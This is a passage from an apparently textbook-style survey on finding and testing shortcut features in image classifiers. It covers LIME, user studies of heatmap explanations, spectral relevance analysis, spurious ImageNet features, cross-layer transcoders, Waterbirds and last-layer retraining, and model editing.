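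The distinction can affect LIME's results. Snow is both paler and smoother than grass, so a classifier could use either property to tell them apart. Suppose one rule uses paleness and another uses the amount of fine edges, both measured from 0 to 1. In each rule, a positive score means "wolf".

| Ground | Paleness | Edges | Score from 4 × (paleness − 0.65) | Score from 4 × (0.45 − edges) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
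| Snow | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Grass | 0.4 | 0.8 | −1.0 | −1.4 |
| Grey patch | 0.5 | 0 | −0.6 | 1.8 |

The paleness rule and the edge rule give the same answers on snow and on grass. If the classifier uses the paleness rule, greying out the snow changes its answer to "husky", so LIME highlights the snow. If it uses the edge rule, greying out the snow raises the wolf score slightly, because the grey patch is even smoother than snow (ignoring the new edges around the patch). LIME then doesn't highlight the snow, although the classifier depends on the ground just as much. In the published explanation of the misclassified husky, LIME highlighted the snow, which suggests that the classifier relied at least partly on paleness or colour.

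The reconstruction by van Busschbach had related problems. Changing the random seed or filling the hidden superpixels with black instead of grey changed which regions LIME highlighted, though the bias towards snow was still visible in both cases. For a husky without snow, LIME gave every superpixel a weight of zero. Greying out parts of that picture never added any white, so the classifier labelled every copy "husky" and LIME had no differences to explain. That version recorded only the classifier's label for each copy, whereas recording the probability would have preserved smaller changes.

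### A larger test with control groups

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran a larger experiment that fixed several of these weaknesses. They argue that someone who understands a classifier should be able to predict its answers, including the wrong ones. They collected data from 1,150 people online and, after screening, kept 242 for a husky–wolf task, 240 for a task with leaves and 241 for a task with foxes.

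The husky–wolf task used InceptionV1 and photographs similar to the original ones, chosen to bias the model towards the background. In each of three sessions, participants studied five photographs with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers to seven new ones. Explanations appeared only with the first five, so participants had to learn a rule they could apply without help. The classifier was wrong on half of the photographs, so someone who just named the animal would score 50%.

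Each participant was in one of eight groups. Six groups each saw heatmaps from a different attribution method, which marks the parts of a picture that matter most to the classifier's answer. A baseline group saw no explanations. A control group saw maps of visually striking areas that had nothing to do with the classifier, in case any heatmap makes people pay more attention. LIME was not among the six methods. The method most similar to it was Occlusion, which covers one patch of the picture at a time and records how the classifier's score changes.

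The utility score is a group's accuracy divided by the baseline group's accuracy, combined over the three sessions. Bold marks the methods that were significantly better than no explanation:

| Explanation | Husky–wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated map (control) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
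| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |

On the husky–wolf task, the baseline group correctly predicted about 62% of the classifier's answers and the Grad-CAM group about 82%. Grad-CAM builds its heatmap from a late layer's coarse grid, which suits a large area such as the ground. The control group did slightly worse than the baseline group, so the improvement didn't come from just having a heatmap. These results are stronger evidence than the original experiment that explanations help people discover that a classifier relies on the background.

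The leaves came from two plant families that people can't distinguish by overall shape, and explanations helped only a little. The best explanation methods also differed from those for huskies and wolves. Saliency, which marks individual pixels, was among the weakest on the animals but did well on the leaves, where the classifier seems to use fine details such as veins and margins.

No method helped people in the fox task, where a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had to separate red foxes from kit foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps fail here because they show where the evidence is but not what it is. A bright spot on a fox's ear doesn't show whether the classifier responds to the ear's width, its point or its colour. In support of this, they found that methods were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. But the comparison covers only three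 tasks, which also differed in their classifiers and in how familiar the classes were. The heatmaps' scores on a standard test of faithfulness didn't predict which ones would help people.

### Showing people what the classifier responds to

If people need to know both what the classifier responds to and where, explanations that show both should work better. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) tested this in *CRAFT* with the same three tasks. Their method takes many crops from photographs that a classifier assigns to one class and breaks the crops' activations down into a few recurring patterns, or concepts. It shows people the crops that express each concept most strongly and marks where the concept appears in a given picture.

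On the husky–wolf task, people who saw these explanations correctly predicted 90.6%, 97.3% and 95.5% of the classifier's answers in the three sessions, for a utility of 1.53. On the foxes, the utility was 0.87, and again no method beat the baseline. The extra information helped most on a task where heatmaps already worked, and it didn't help on the task whose failure it was supposed to explain. CRAFT's crops may not isolate the details that distinguish the foxes, or the proposed reason for the failure may be wrong.

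The groups in this study were small. According to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), 32 people on the husky–wolf task saw CRAFT's full explanations and 22 saw those of ACE, an older concept-based method. Fel and colleagues compared the groups with the baseline group from the earlier study.

Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VisionLogic*, used the same design with 161 new participants on the husky–wolf task and a new baseline group. ACE's utility was 1.01, compared with 1.15 in the CRAFT study. The difference came mainly from the baseline group, which was right 68% of the time in the new study and 62% in the old one. People who saw ACE's explanations averaged 69% and 71%. The two studies may not have used the same photographs or classifiers, since the baseline scores on the foxes also differed widely. Geng and colleagues report that their method, which highlights a region only if blurring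 it switches off a feature behind the prediction, was significantly more useful than ACE and CRAFT on the husky–wolf task. Their baseline group had 25 people, so a few unusually observant participants could noticeably lower the utility of every method.

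## Finding shortcut features inside trained classifiers

The participants in the husky–wolf experiments studied classifiers that researchers had biased on purpose. Someone who inspects an ordinary classifier doesn't know in advance whether it relies on a shortcut, or which one. One way to search for a shortcut is to work backwards from the class score through the features that produced it.

### From the class score to a suspect

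The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the score to explain, such as the wolf logit minus the husky logit.
2. List the features that contribute most to it.
3. Name each feature from the pictures that activate it, strongly and weakly, and from the weights that lead into it.
4. Ask whether the named property belongs to the intended concept.
5. Turn each property that doesn't belong into a prediction about new pictures, and check the prediction.

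In a classifier whose last step is a weighted sum, the second step is simple arithmetic. The wolf score's lead over the husky score is larger, on average, for photographs of wolves than for photographs of huskies. The gap between the two averages divides exactly among the last-layer channels:

$$\text{gap} = \sum_k (w_{\text{wolf},k} - w_{\text{husky},k})\,(\bar a_k^{\,\text{wolves}} - \bar a_k^{\,\text{huskies}}),$$

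where $\bar a_k^{\,\text{wolves}}$ is channel $k$'s average activation on the wolf photographs. Suppose a classifier has four channels with these values:

| Channel | Weight to wolf minus weight to husky | Average on wolves | Average on huskies | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 0.05 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.005 |
| Long muzzle | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.72 |
| Blue eyes | −0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.64 |
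| Pale, smooth ground | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 1.40 |

The fur channel is the most active on both animals but hardly affects the choice between them. The ground channel accounts for about half of the gap. It is a suspected shortcut because the ground isn't part of the intended concept.

The same numbers imply that putting snow under a husky standing on grass should raise the wolf score relative to the husky score by about 1.4. The classifier should then label as "wolf" any husky it now gets right by a smaller margin. If the channel's name is right, white sand should have a similar effect. If neither change affects the score, the inspector has misnamed the channel or overlooked another one that compensates for it.

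### The tag on the horse pictures

An early case shows the last three steps, though with heatmaps instead of named features. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs covering 20 classes of object. One was a deep neural network. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that summarises the local edge patterns in several regions of the picture as one long list of numbers, then takes a weighted sum of those numbers.

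The two models were almost equally good at recognising horses, with an average precision of 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the older model. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks pictures of horses above the rest. The researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation to see what each model relied on. This method works backwards through the model's calculation, dividing its score for an image among the inputs at each step, until every pixel has a share and the shares add up to the score. The network's heatmaps of these shares centred on the horse and rider. Some of the older model's heatmaps centred on the lower left corner, where the photographs had a small copyright tag.

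About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, because those pictures came from the same online collection. When the researchers removed the tag from a horse picture, the older model no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the older model classified it as a horse. People had used these pictures as a benchmark for years without noticing the tags.

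The tag can't explain the model's success on the other four fifths of the horses. To find out what else the model used, Lapuschkin and colleagues made a heatmap for every horse picture, shrank the heatmaps to 20 by 20 squares, and had a program group the ones that looked alike. This method, which they call spectral relevance analysis, produced four groups: horses with riders, tags on upright pictures, tags on wide pictures, and the hurdles and other surroundings of riding competitions. Grouping the photographs themselves did not separate the tagged ones, since a tag covers only a few pixels.

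The same analysis revealed a shortcut in the deep network that the researchers had missed when they inspected its heatmaps by eye. The network takes square pictures, so they had padded non-square ones by repeating the pixels at the border. For aeroplanes, this mostly produced plain blue bands, which the network had learned to use as evidence of an aeroplane. Padding the pictures differently strongly changed its scores.

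Testing a suspected shortcut requires an intervention, because a classifier's recognition rate can vary with a feature it doesn't rely on. The deep network also recognised horses at a different rate when a hurdle was in the picture, but its heatmaps centred on the jumping horse and its rider. Photographers tend to take such pictures from the front in mid-jump, so the horse's pose also differs, which could explain the different rate.

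Grouping heatmaps works best for a cue that stays in one place and appears in only some of the pictures. A cue that appears in different places would produce different-looking heatmaps. If every wolf stood in snow, the heatmaps might form a single group, with no other group to compare it with.

### Noodles and baseballs

To predict how adding an object to a picture would affect a classifier's output, a researcher has to know what kind of thing the classifier responds to, which a heatmap doesn't show. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues made such predictions for InceptionV1 in *Activation Atlas* (2019). They recorded activations from a million photographs, arranged the activations so that similar ones were close together, averaged those within each small area, and made a feature visualization for each average. The resulting map shows what a layer represents, and they could limit it to the parts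 that support a chosen class.

When the researchers compared the maps for "frying pan" and "wok", they found something like noodles in the wok's map. They predicted that noodles would count as evidence for a wok, and pasting a picture of noodles onto a photograph of a frying pan changed the classifier's answer to "wok". The map for "great white shark" contained a pattern like the stitching on a baseball, and pasting a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale changed the answer to "great white shark".

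Noodles probably appear in many photographs of woks, so they fit the definition of a shortcut. Baseballs don't appear with sharks, but the network may use the same detector for red stitching on white leather and a shark's open mouth. If so, the baseball works because the detector is too broad, not because of a coincidence in the training photographs. A correct prediction shows that the researcher has understood something about the network, but the explanation for it can still be wrong.

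### A search through all of ImageNet

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) applied the procedure to all 1,000 ImageNet classes in *Spurious Features Everywhere*. They used a ResNet-50 trained to withstand small, deliberate changes to its input, because feature visualization produces recognisable objects in such a network but mostly noise in an ordinary one.

The last layer of this network has 2,048 neurons, too many to examine for each class. For a class $c$, the researchers computed each neuron's contribution $\psi_j(x) = w_{cj}\,a_j(x)$ on that class's training photographs and applied principal component analysis. This finds directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$, each a weighted combination of the contributions, along which the photographs differ most from one another. The logit then splits into one term per direction plus a constant:

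$$z_c(x) = \text{constant} + \sum_l \alpha_l(x), \qquad \alpha_l(x) = \Big(\sum_j v_{lj}\Big)\Big(\sum_j v_{lj}\,\big[\psi_j(x) - \bar\psi_j\big]\Big),$$

where $\bar\psi_j$ is the average contribution over the class. So $\alpha_l(x)$ is the number of points that direction $l$ adds to the logit, compared with an average photograph of the class.

For each class, the researchers made visualizations for the 128 directions with the most variation and kept the ten that the network most confidently assigned to the class. One researcher looked at each visualization, the five training photographs with the highest $\alpha_l$, and their heatmaps. The researcher marked a direction as spurious if the visualization mainly showed something other than the class's object, the photographs all contained that thing, and the heatmaps centred on it. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in all. After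 a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features in 233 classes remained.

The visualization of one of the directions for "hummingbird" showed a bird feeder and no bird. About 15% of the class's training photographs show a feeder. The researchers also found graffiti for "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves for "koala".

They predicted that pictures with only the feeder, the graffiti or the leaves would get the class's label. To test this, they sorted nine million photographs from another collection, OpenImages, by $\alpha_l$. Among the top 625 that the network assigned to each class, they found between 77 (for hummingbirds) and 179 (for freight cars) that didn't show the object and that three ordinary networks also assigned to the class. Many of the "hummingbirds" were red flowers, which the parts of a feeder imitate. All four networks also labelled photographs of bees on a feeder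 "hummingbird", although "bee" is an ImageNet class.

These are real photographs without pasted objects or masked areas. They show that the cue can produce the answer in several networks, but not how often it does, because the researchers picked them from the very top of a ranking of nine million. The test also requires the cue to work without the object, so it would miss snow that raises the wolf score only beneath an animal.

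Accuracy on ImageNet's test photographs is a poor way to detect reliance on the feeder, because few of the photographs show a feeder without a hummingbird. Other cues do cause errors on these photographs. For example, jets of water appear with both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, and the networks label many fountains "fireboat".

### Comparing networks on the cues alone

Neuhaus and colleagues turned 100 of these features into a test set, with 75 photographs that show each cue without the object. The score is the chance that a network gives a higher class probability to a random photograph of the object than to a random photograph of the cue. A network that ignored the cues should score close to 1, and a score of 0.5 would mean that it couldn't tell the two apart.

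The network used in the search scored 0.630. A large modern convolutional network scored 0.803, and a vision transformer scored 0.850. The same kind of transformer scored 0.917 when first trained on a larger version of ImageNet, whose roughly 21,000 classes include some objects that had been shortcuts, such as bird feeders. But even these networks did poorly on some classes, including flagpoles, where the cue was American flags, and bookshops, where it was shopfronts.

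The comparison is somewhat unfair to the first network. The researchers ranked the photographs by that network's components and kept those that at least two of four networks, including the first, misclassified. Part of its low score therefore comes from this selection.

They also removed the positive part of each marked $\alpha_l$ from the class's logit. The score rose from 0.630 to 0.763, while accuracy on ImageNet fell from 57.4% to 56.8%. Some of the lost answers had been right only because of the cue, for example on ice-hockey photographs where the crop had cut off the puck.

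### A search within one class can miss the commonest cue

An earlier search, *Salient ImageNet*, missed the feeder, perhaps because it ranked single neurons by their average contribution to a class. Suppose a feeder adds 4 points to the hummingbird logit in 15% of the photographs, and the bird's beak adds 2 points in all of them. The feeder's average contribution is 0.6 and the beak's is 2, so the beak ranks higher. A method based on variation would put the feeder first, because the variance of its contribution is $4^2 \times 0.15 \times 0.85 = 2.04$, while the beak's is zero.

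That advantage becomes a weakness when a cue nearly always accompanies the class. If snow adds 4 points in 95% of the wolf photographs and none in the rest, its variance is only 0.76. If it adds 4 points in every one, the variance is zero, and the snow's whole contribution becomes part of the constant. In practice the amount of snow would vary, so some variance would remain, but the more consistently snow accompanies wolves, the less it stands out among photographs of wolves. Comparing wolves with huskies, as in the table of four channels, avoids this problem but puts muzzles and snow on the same list.

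### Cross-layer transcoders

All of these searches start from particular pictures. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, propose instead to read the connections between features from fixed weights and to let a program pick out the shortcuts. They use a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder receives the input of an MLP block and learns to predict the block's output, so it imitates a step of the network's calculation, whereas a sparse autoencoder rebuilds its own input. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature found in one layer can contribute to the predicted outputs of that layer and all later ones.

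If $x^l$ is the input to the MLP block in layer $l$ at one position, the transcoder computes

$$f^l = \phi(W_{\text{enc}}^l\,x^l), \qquad \hat y^l = \sum_{l' \le l} W_{\text{dec}}^{l' \to l}\, f^{l'}.$$

The function $\phi$ sets small values to zero, and $\hat y^l$ is the predicted output of the block. Training reduces the prediction error over all layers together and, as in a sparse autoencoder, penalizes active features. The researchers trained transcoders with 6,144 features per layer for CLIP, for DINO (which learns from pictures without labels) and for a vision transformer trained on ImageNet's labels.

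A feature $s$ adds a fixed vector to the residual stream in each layer it writes to, and a later feature $t$ reads the stream with a fixed list of weights. The weight between them is therefore

$$w_{s \to t} = \Big(\sum_{l} d_{s,l}\Big) \cdot e_t,$$

where $d_{s,l}$ is what $s$ writes in layer $l$, $e_t$ is what $t$ reads with, and the sum runs over the layers between them. For example, if $s$ writes (0.5, 0) in one layer and (0.3, 0.4) in the next, the total is (0.8, 0.4). If $t$ reads with (1, 0.5), the weight is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0. No photograph enters this calculation.

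Because the stream holds features in superposition, two unrelated features can have a large weight between them and almost never be active together. Chen and colleagues therefore multiply each weight by how often both features are active:

$$\hat w_{s \to t} = P(s \text{ and } t \text{ both active}) \times w_{s \to t}.$$

A weight of 2.0 between features that are active together 0.1% of the time becomes 0.002, while a weight of 0.5 between features that are active together 20% of the time becomes 0.1.

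To check that the resulting weights matter, the researchers took 50 random ImageNet classes. For each, they applied mean ablation to the ten upstream features with the largest weights and measured the network's accuracy:

| Network | Intact | Ten random features removed | Top ten by raw weight | Top ten by joint activity alone | Top ten by the combined weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
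| DINO | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Transformer trained on labels | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

In all three networks, the combined weight found more important features than either part alone. Random features are a weak comparison because many of them are probably inactive on the class's pictures. Joint activity is a better comparison, and the combined weight clearly beats it for CLIP. CLIP's accuracy rose by six points when the researchers removed random features, so differences of a few points may be noise.

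The check shows that the selected features matter for the class, but not that they act through the connections in the diagram, since replacing a feature's activation removes its effect along every path. The weight $w_{s \to t}$ also leaves out the attention heads, which can change information about a snowy patch before it reaches the class token. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method mainly captures the MLP blocks and doesn't fully capture causal relations.

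### A rule based on how rarely a feature appears

To find shortcuts, the program first selects the feature that most affects a class's logit. For each upstream feature, it then compares the weight to the selected feature with the rate at which the two features are active together on photographs of the class from ImageNet and two other collections. A feature with a high weight and a low rate is "spurious", because the network relies on something that seldom accompanies the class. A feature with a high weight and a high rate is "causal", and one with a low weight and a high rate is "non-discriminative".

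Chen and colleagues show results for two classes. The program flags graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird", which Neuhaus and colleagues had already published as examples. This agreement is encouraging, but two known cases aren't enough to estimate how many shortcuts the rule misses or how many proper features it flags. A person still has to look at pictures to learn that a flagged feature represents graffiti.

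The rule's two requirements also conflict. The weights in the circuit already include the rate of joint activity, so a feature with a low rate needs a very large raw weight to rank high. But the researchers had treated large raw weights between features that are rarely active together as interference. The conflict is milder if the rates differ between ordinary photographs and those used for the search.

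The larger problem is that rarity is a poor substitute for the question of whether a feature belongs to the intended concept. Consider how the rule would treat some possible features of a wolf classifier:

| Feature with a high weight to "wolf" | Share of the wolf photographs that show it | The rule's label | Is it really a shortcut? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muzzle | 95% | causal | no |
| Bared teeth | 5% | spurious | no |
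| Snow, if the photographs show wolves in many places | 20% | spurious | yes |
| Snow, if the photographs resemble the training set | 90% | causal | yes |

The rule would fail to flag snow as spurious in the last row, where the shortcut is strongest. Chen and colleagues call a feature spurious if it rarely accompanies the class in an "unbiased environment", and they combine three collections to get closer to one. But if photographers everywhere like to show wolves in snow, all three collections will share the bias. Someone who has plenty of photos of wolves without snow can run the classifier on them and count the mistakes, and the rule can then help name the cause.

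### Language models as judges of features

Someone who knows what a wolf is can recognize snow as a shortcut even if snow is common in the wolf pictures. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5, a language model that can view images, make this kind of judgement for a classifier trained to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that is clearly visible on the X-ray. The researchers chose 1,152 training X-rays so that every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and no other patient did. A rule based on rarity would approve the drain, because it is present in every case of the disease.

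The classifier was a weighted sum on top of RAD-DINO, a fixed network for X-rays. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 entries on that network's output and kept the 120 entries that best separated the two classes. For each entry, the judge received the five X-rays that activated it most, with the active area highlighted, and gave scores from 0 to 10. The judge had no information about which X-rays had drains.

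The researchers used two sets of instructions. In the first, they stated that every patient with the disease had a drain and asked how specifically the entry marked a tube or line. In the second, they asked only whether the entry marked something that isn't evidence of a collapsed lung. A cut-off of 8 left 24 entries with the first set and 38 with the second. The second, more general set also picked up electrodes, lettering and image borders. It didn't mention drains, but it gave medical devices as an example of a misleading cue, which is a substantial hint.

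Fel and colleagues evaluate the judge by how much its choices improve a classifier. They don't compare its scores with those of radiologists, so its error rate is unknown. The two sets of answers give some idea of its consistency. They share 18 entries, but the judge confidently called six others tubes under one set of instructions and scored them below 8 as misleading cues under the other. A tube is a misleading cue in this task, so the answers for those six conflict, unless the scores were just below 8.

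The researchers then used the selected entries to estimate which directions in the network's output represent the misleading cues, and trained the classifier with a penalty for relying on them. They measured accuracy in each of the four groups defined by whether patients had the disease and whether they had a drain, and reported the lowest. It was 33.3% after ordinary training and 56.0% after training on a balanced set of X-rays. With the judge's entries, several versions of the penalty gave 56.0% or higher. The direction that the researchers had computed from labels for the drains also lay almost entirely within the space spanned by the estimated directions.

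This is good evidence that the judge's selection included the drain signal. The evidence that the method did better than balanced training is weak, because each of the four test groups had only 25 patients, and chance can easily move an accuracy near 56% by ten points. The method also relied partly on drain labels. The judge didn't use them, but the researchers estimated the directions on 600 X-rays balanced for both disease and drains. They needed such a set to compare patients who had the same diagnosis but differed in whether they had a drain.

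A judge that sees only the top five pictures can also make the mistakes that people make with top examples. One sign of a collapsed lung is a thin line at the lung's edge. An entry might respond most strongly to drains and more weakly to that line, and the judge would see only the drains. Showing the judge X-rays with moderate activations would help, as similar examples helped the language model that Gu and colleagues tested on bird photographs.

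## Testing whether a classifier uses a feature

Inspection can turn up a snow detector that the classifier doesn't rely on to separate wolves from huskies. To measure reliance on snow, a researcher would set the snow signal $s$ to a high value and then to a low one, keep everything else fixed, and record how far the wolf score's lead over the husky score, $m$, moves. Averaged over $N$ photographs, this is

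$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \big[\,m(x,\, s=\text{high}) - m(x,\, s=\text{low})\,\big].$$

Setting $s$ to 1 and then 0 gives an $R$ of 3 for model A in the constructed example and 0 for model B. The average can hide differences between photographs, for instance if snow matters only when it lies beneath an animal. Counting changed labels is even cruder, because a photograph where "wolf" leads by 5 points keeps its label when that lead falls by 3.

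### Changing the picture and changing the network

In practice, nobody can change only the snow signal. Researchers instead edit the picture, for example by replacing the background, or ablate a network component that seems to carry the signal.

Editing the snow out of a picture affects every component that responds to snow, including those nobody has found. But a pasted background also brings different lighting and a cut edge around the animal, and the new background may itself be evidence for a class, as grass is for "husky". One useful control is to replace the snow with other snow. If the score changes as much as it did with the new background, the change comes from the editing rather than the loss of snow.

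Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021) automated such edits in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*. One program found the pixels that showed a concept such as grass, and another gave those pixels a different look. Changing the grass reduced a VGG16 classifier's accuracy on ImageNet's croquet balls by 25%, but didn't change its accuracy on collies. Grass is common in images of both classes. The network must represent grass in some form for the change to affect its accuracy on croquet balls, but it doesn't seem to need grass to recognize collies. The effect also depends on the replacement. Giving plants a floral pattern hurt accuracy on damselflies 15% more than making the plants snowy.

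Ablation tests a particular component, but that component may carry other information, and other components may carry the same signal. The replacement value can also do damage of its own. A fair control removes equally active components chosen at random. Since the two methods have different weaknesses, it helps to compare their results:

| Replacing the snow in the picture | Ablating a suspected snow component | Likely explanations |
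|---|---|---|
| changes the score | changes the score | the classifier uses snow, partly through this component |
| changes the score | no change | other components carry the snow signal, or the edit changed something else |
| no change | changes the score | the component carries other information, or the ablation did general damage |
| no change | no change | the classifier doesn't use snow on these pictures, or another cue is enough for the full score |

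### The units behind "ski resort"

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, studied a VGG-16 network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They ablated each of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer in turn by setting it to zero, without retraining, and measured how well the network could still tell one kind of scene from all the others. For "ski resort", the four units whose removal reduced performance the most detect snow, mountains, houses and trees.

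The intact network scored 81.4% on ski resorts, in a balanced test where chance is 50%. Removing those four units together lowered the score to 64.0%, and removing the 20 most important units lowered it to 53.5%. When the researchers kept only those 20 and removed the other 492, the network still scored 77.7%. They ranked the units on training photographs and measured accuracy on held-out ones, so the result doesn't come from picking units that happened to matter on the test photographs.

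The balanced score understates the damage, because a network that never output "ski resort" would still score 50%. If the network rarely labels other scenes "ski resort", the drop from 81.4% to 64.0% and then 53.5% means that the share of ski resorts it recognises fell from about 63% to about 28% and then about 7%.

Removing the 20 units lowered accuracy over all 365 classes only from 53.3% to 52.6%. Getting every image in one class wrong can lower that average by less than 0.3 points, so overall accuracy is a poor way to judge whether a unit matters. An earlier ablation study had suggested that units that respond selectively to one class might even harm a network's performance, but *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reported that selectivity predicts fairly well how much a unit matters to particular classes.

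The four-unit result shows that the classifier relies on a group of cues that includes snow, but not how much of the loss is due to snow alone. For this class, snow is legitimate context rather than a shortcut.

### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

It is easier to test whether a classifier relies on the background with pictures in which the object and background have already been separated. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) introduced Waterbirds, a set of such pictures that Gandelsman and colleagues later used to test CLIP. Each picture shows a bird cut out of a photograph and pasted onto a scene of land or water. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training pictures but is independent of the bird in the test pictures. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) lists 4,795 pictures for training, 1,199 for validation and 5,794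 for testing.

Bird and background together define four groups, and worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four accuracies:

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g}\; P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{group } g).$$

A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of pictures like those in the training set, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero.

Worst-group accuracy covers only the groups someone has defined, and each group's accuracy is an average. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the smaller groups. Most of the repair methods it tested then had notably lower worst-group accuracy, with a drop of about 34.7% for one method. A good score on Waterbirds may therefore depend partly on which birds are in the mismatched pictures.

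### The bird features were there all along

A low worst-group accuracy could mean that the network never learned to recognise the birds, or that it recognises them but gives the background more weight. To distinguish these, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested networks on the same birds against plain grey in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They had taken ResNet-50 networks pretrained to classify ImageNet and trained them on versions of Waterbirds with different shares of matching backgrounds.

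| Training pictures with a matching background | Worst group, ordinary test pictures | Worst group, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

All three networks recognised the birds about equally well once the background was removed, even the one trained without mismatched pictures. The researchers also ran each bird and each background through a network separately, and the sum of the two logits was close to the logit for the combined picture. The background's evidence is therefore roughly a separate term in the score, as snow is in model A, and it can outweigh the bird's evidence on mismatched pictures.

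If the weights in the last layer are the problem, changing only those should help. Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the last layer of a normally trained network with a new one fitted on about 500 validation pictures, equally divided among the groups, and left the earlier layers unchanged. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly above the 91.4% of Group DRO, a method that uses group labels throughout training. Average accuracy, weighted by how common each group is in the training set, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background had been helping on the matched pictures.

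This is strong evidence that the network represented the birds well, but it doesn't show that training on Waterbirds produced the bird features. ImageNet has its own bird classes, and an ImageNet network that had never trained on Waterbirds reached 88.7% with a new last layer. For a network trained on Waterbirds from scratch, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 6.9% to only 53.9%. On CelebA, a much larger set of portraits where gender serves as a shortcut for hair colour, it raised the accuracy of a network trained from scratch from 39.8% to 85.0%. A network can therefore learn the intended feature alongside a shortcut, but 4,795 pictures of birds seem to be too few for it to learn that feature well from scratch.

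Kirichenko and colleagues also used the pictures of digits above cars and trucks. Shah and colleagues had found networks that classified these pictures by the digit alone. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of training pictures, a new last layer could identify the vehicle with high accuracy. When the digit always matched, the new layer was about as accurate as one fitted to a network trained only on digits, which identified the vehicle 61.4% of the time. In that case, there is little sign that the network had learned anything about vehicles beyond what a digit classifier's features happen to capture.

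### Ablating the background features

Retraining the last layer requires pictures with known backgrounds and doesn't identify the features responsible. Chen and colleagues tried to remove those features directly. They used the cross-layer transcoder they had trained for CLIP and a linear layer fitted to classify the birds. They extracted one circuit from training pictures with water backgrounds and another from those with land backgrounds. They assumed that features in both circuits represent birds and features in only one represent backgrounds, then mean-ablated the background features.

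| Features ablated | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| Suspected background features | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| As many active features chosen at random | 1.00 | 0.22 |

Applying the same selection rule to a sparse autoencoder raised accuracy on waterbirds on land to only 0.53. SpLiCE, a method for which people picked land concepts such as "bamboo" and "forest" by hand, reached 0.60. The transcoder features were therefore more effective targets than the alternatives.

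The gain of 23 points is less clear as a measure of background reliance. An ablation that only added a constant to the waterbird score would also make the classifier label more waterbirds on land correctly and more landbirds on land incorrectly, as in the table. The random ablation seems to have pushed the other way, towards "landbird", so an ablation can move accuracy on these two groups in opposite directions without targeting the background. Testing landbirds on water would help to separate the explanations, because accuracy on them should rise if the classifier relies less on the background and fall if the ablation pushes it towards "waterbird" in general. Chen and colleagues report only the two groups on land.

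The rule for choosing features may also remove some bird features. If most training pictures with water show waterbirds, a detector of webbed feet could appear in the water circuit and be missing from the land circuit. The ablation would then remove it as a background feature.

### Rewriting how a network treats snow

Instead of removing a feature, Santurkar and colleagues changed what a layer does with it. Their main example was a VGG16 network that made mistakes on vehicles in snow. They took one photograph of a police van on a road and made a copy in which snow texture covered the road. Let $k$ be the input to a chosen layer at the snowy patch, and $v$ the layer's output for the original road. The edit changes the layer's weights so that $k$ produces $v$, and later layers receive the signal for road where there is snow. For a layer that only computes weighted sums, the simplest such change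 is

$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^{\top}}{k^{\top}k}.$$

This gives $W'k = v$ and leaves the output unchanged for any input at right angles to $k$. The published method extends this to layers with a ReLU and accounts for the other inputs the layer usually receives, to limit side effects.

The researchers tested the edit on real photographs from seven classes, including school buses, fire engines and motor scooters, with about 20 snowy pictures for most classes. Errors fell across several classes, although the edit had used only the police van. Ordinary further training on the same example didn't help. In a larger test with artificial changes such as wooden wheels, editing with three examples from one class often cut errors in other classes by more than 20 percentage points, while further training usually caused more errors in those classes than it fixed.

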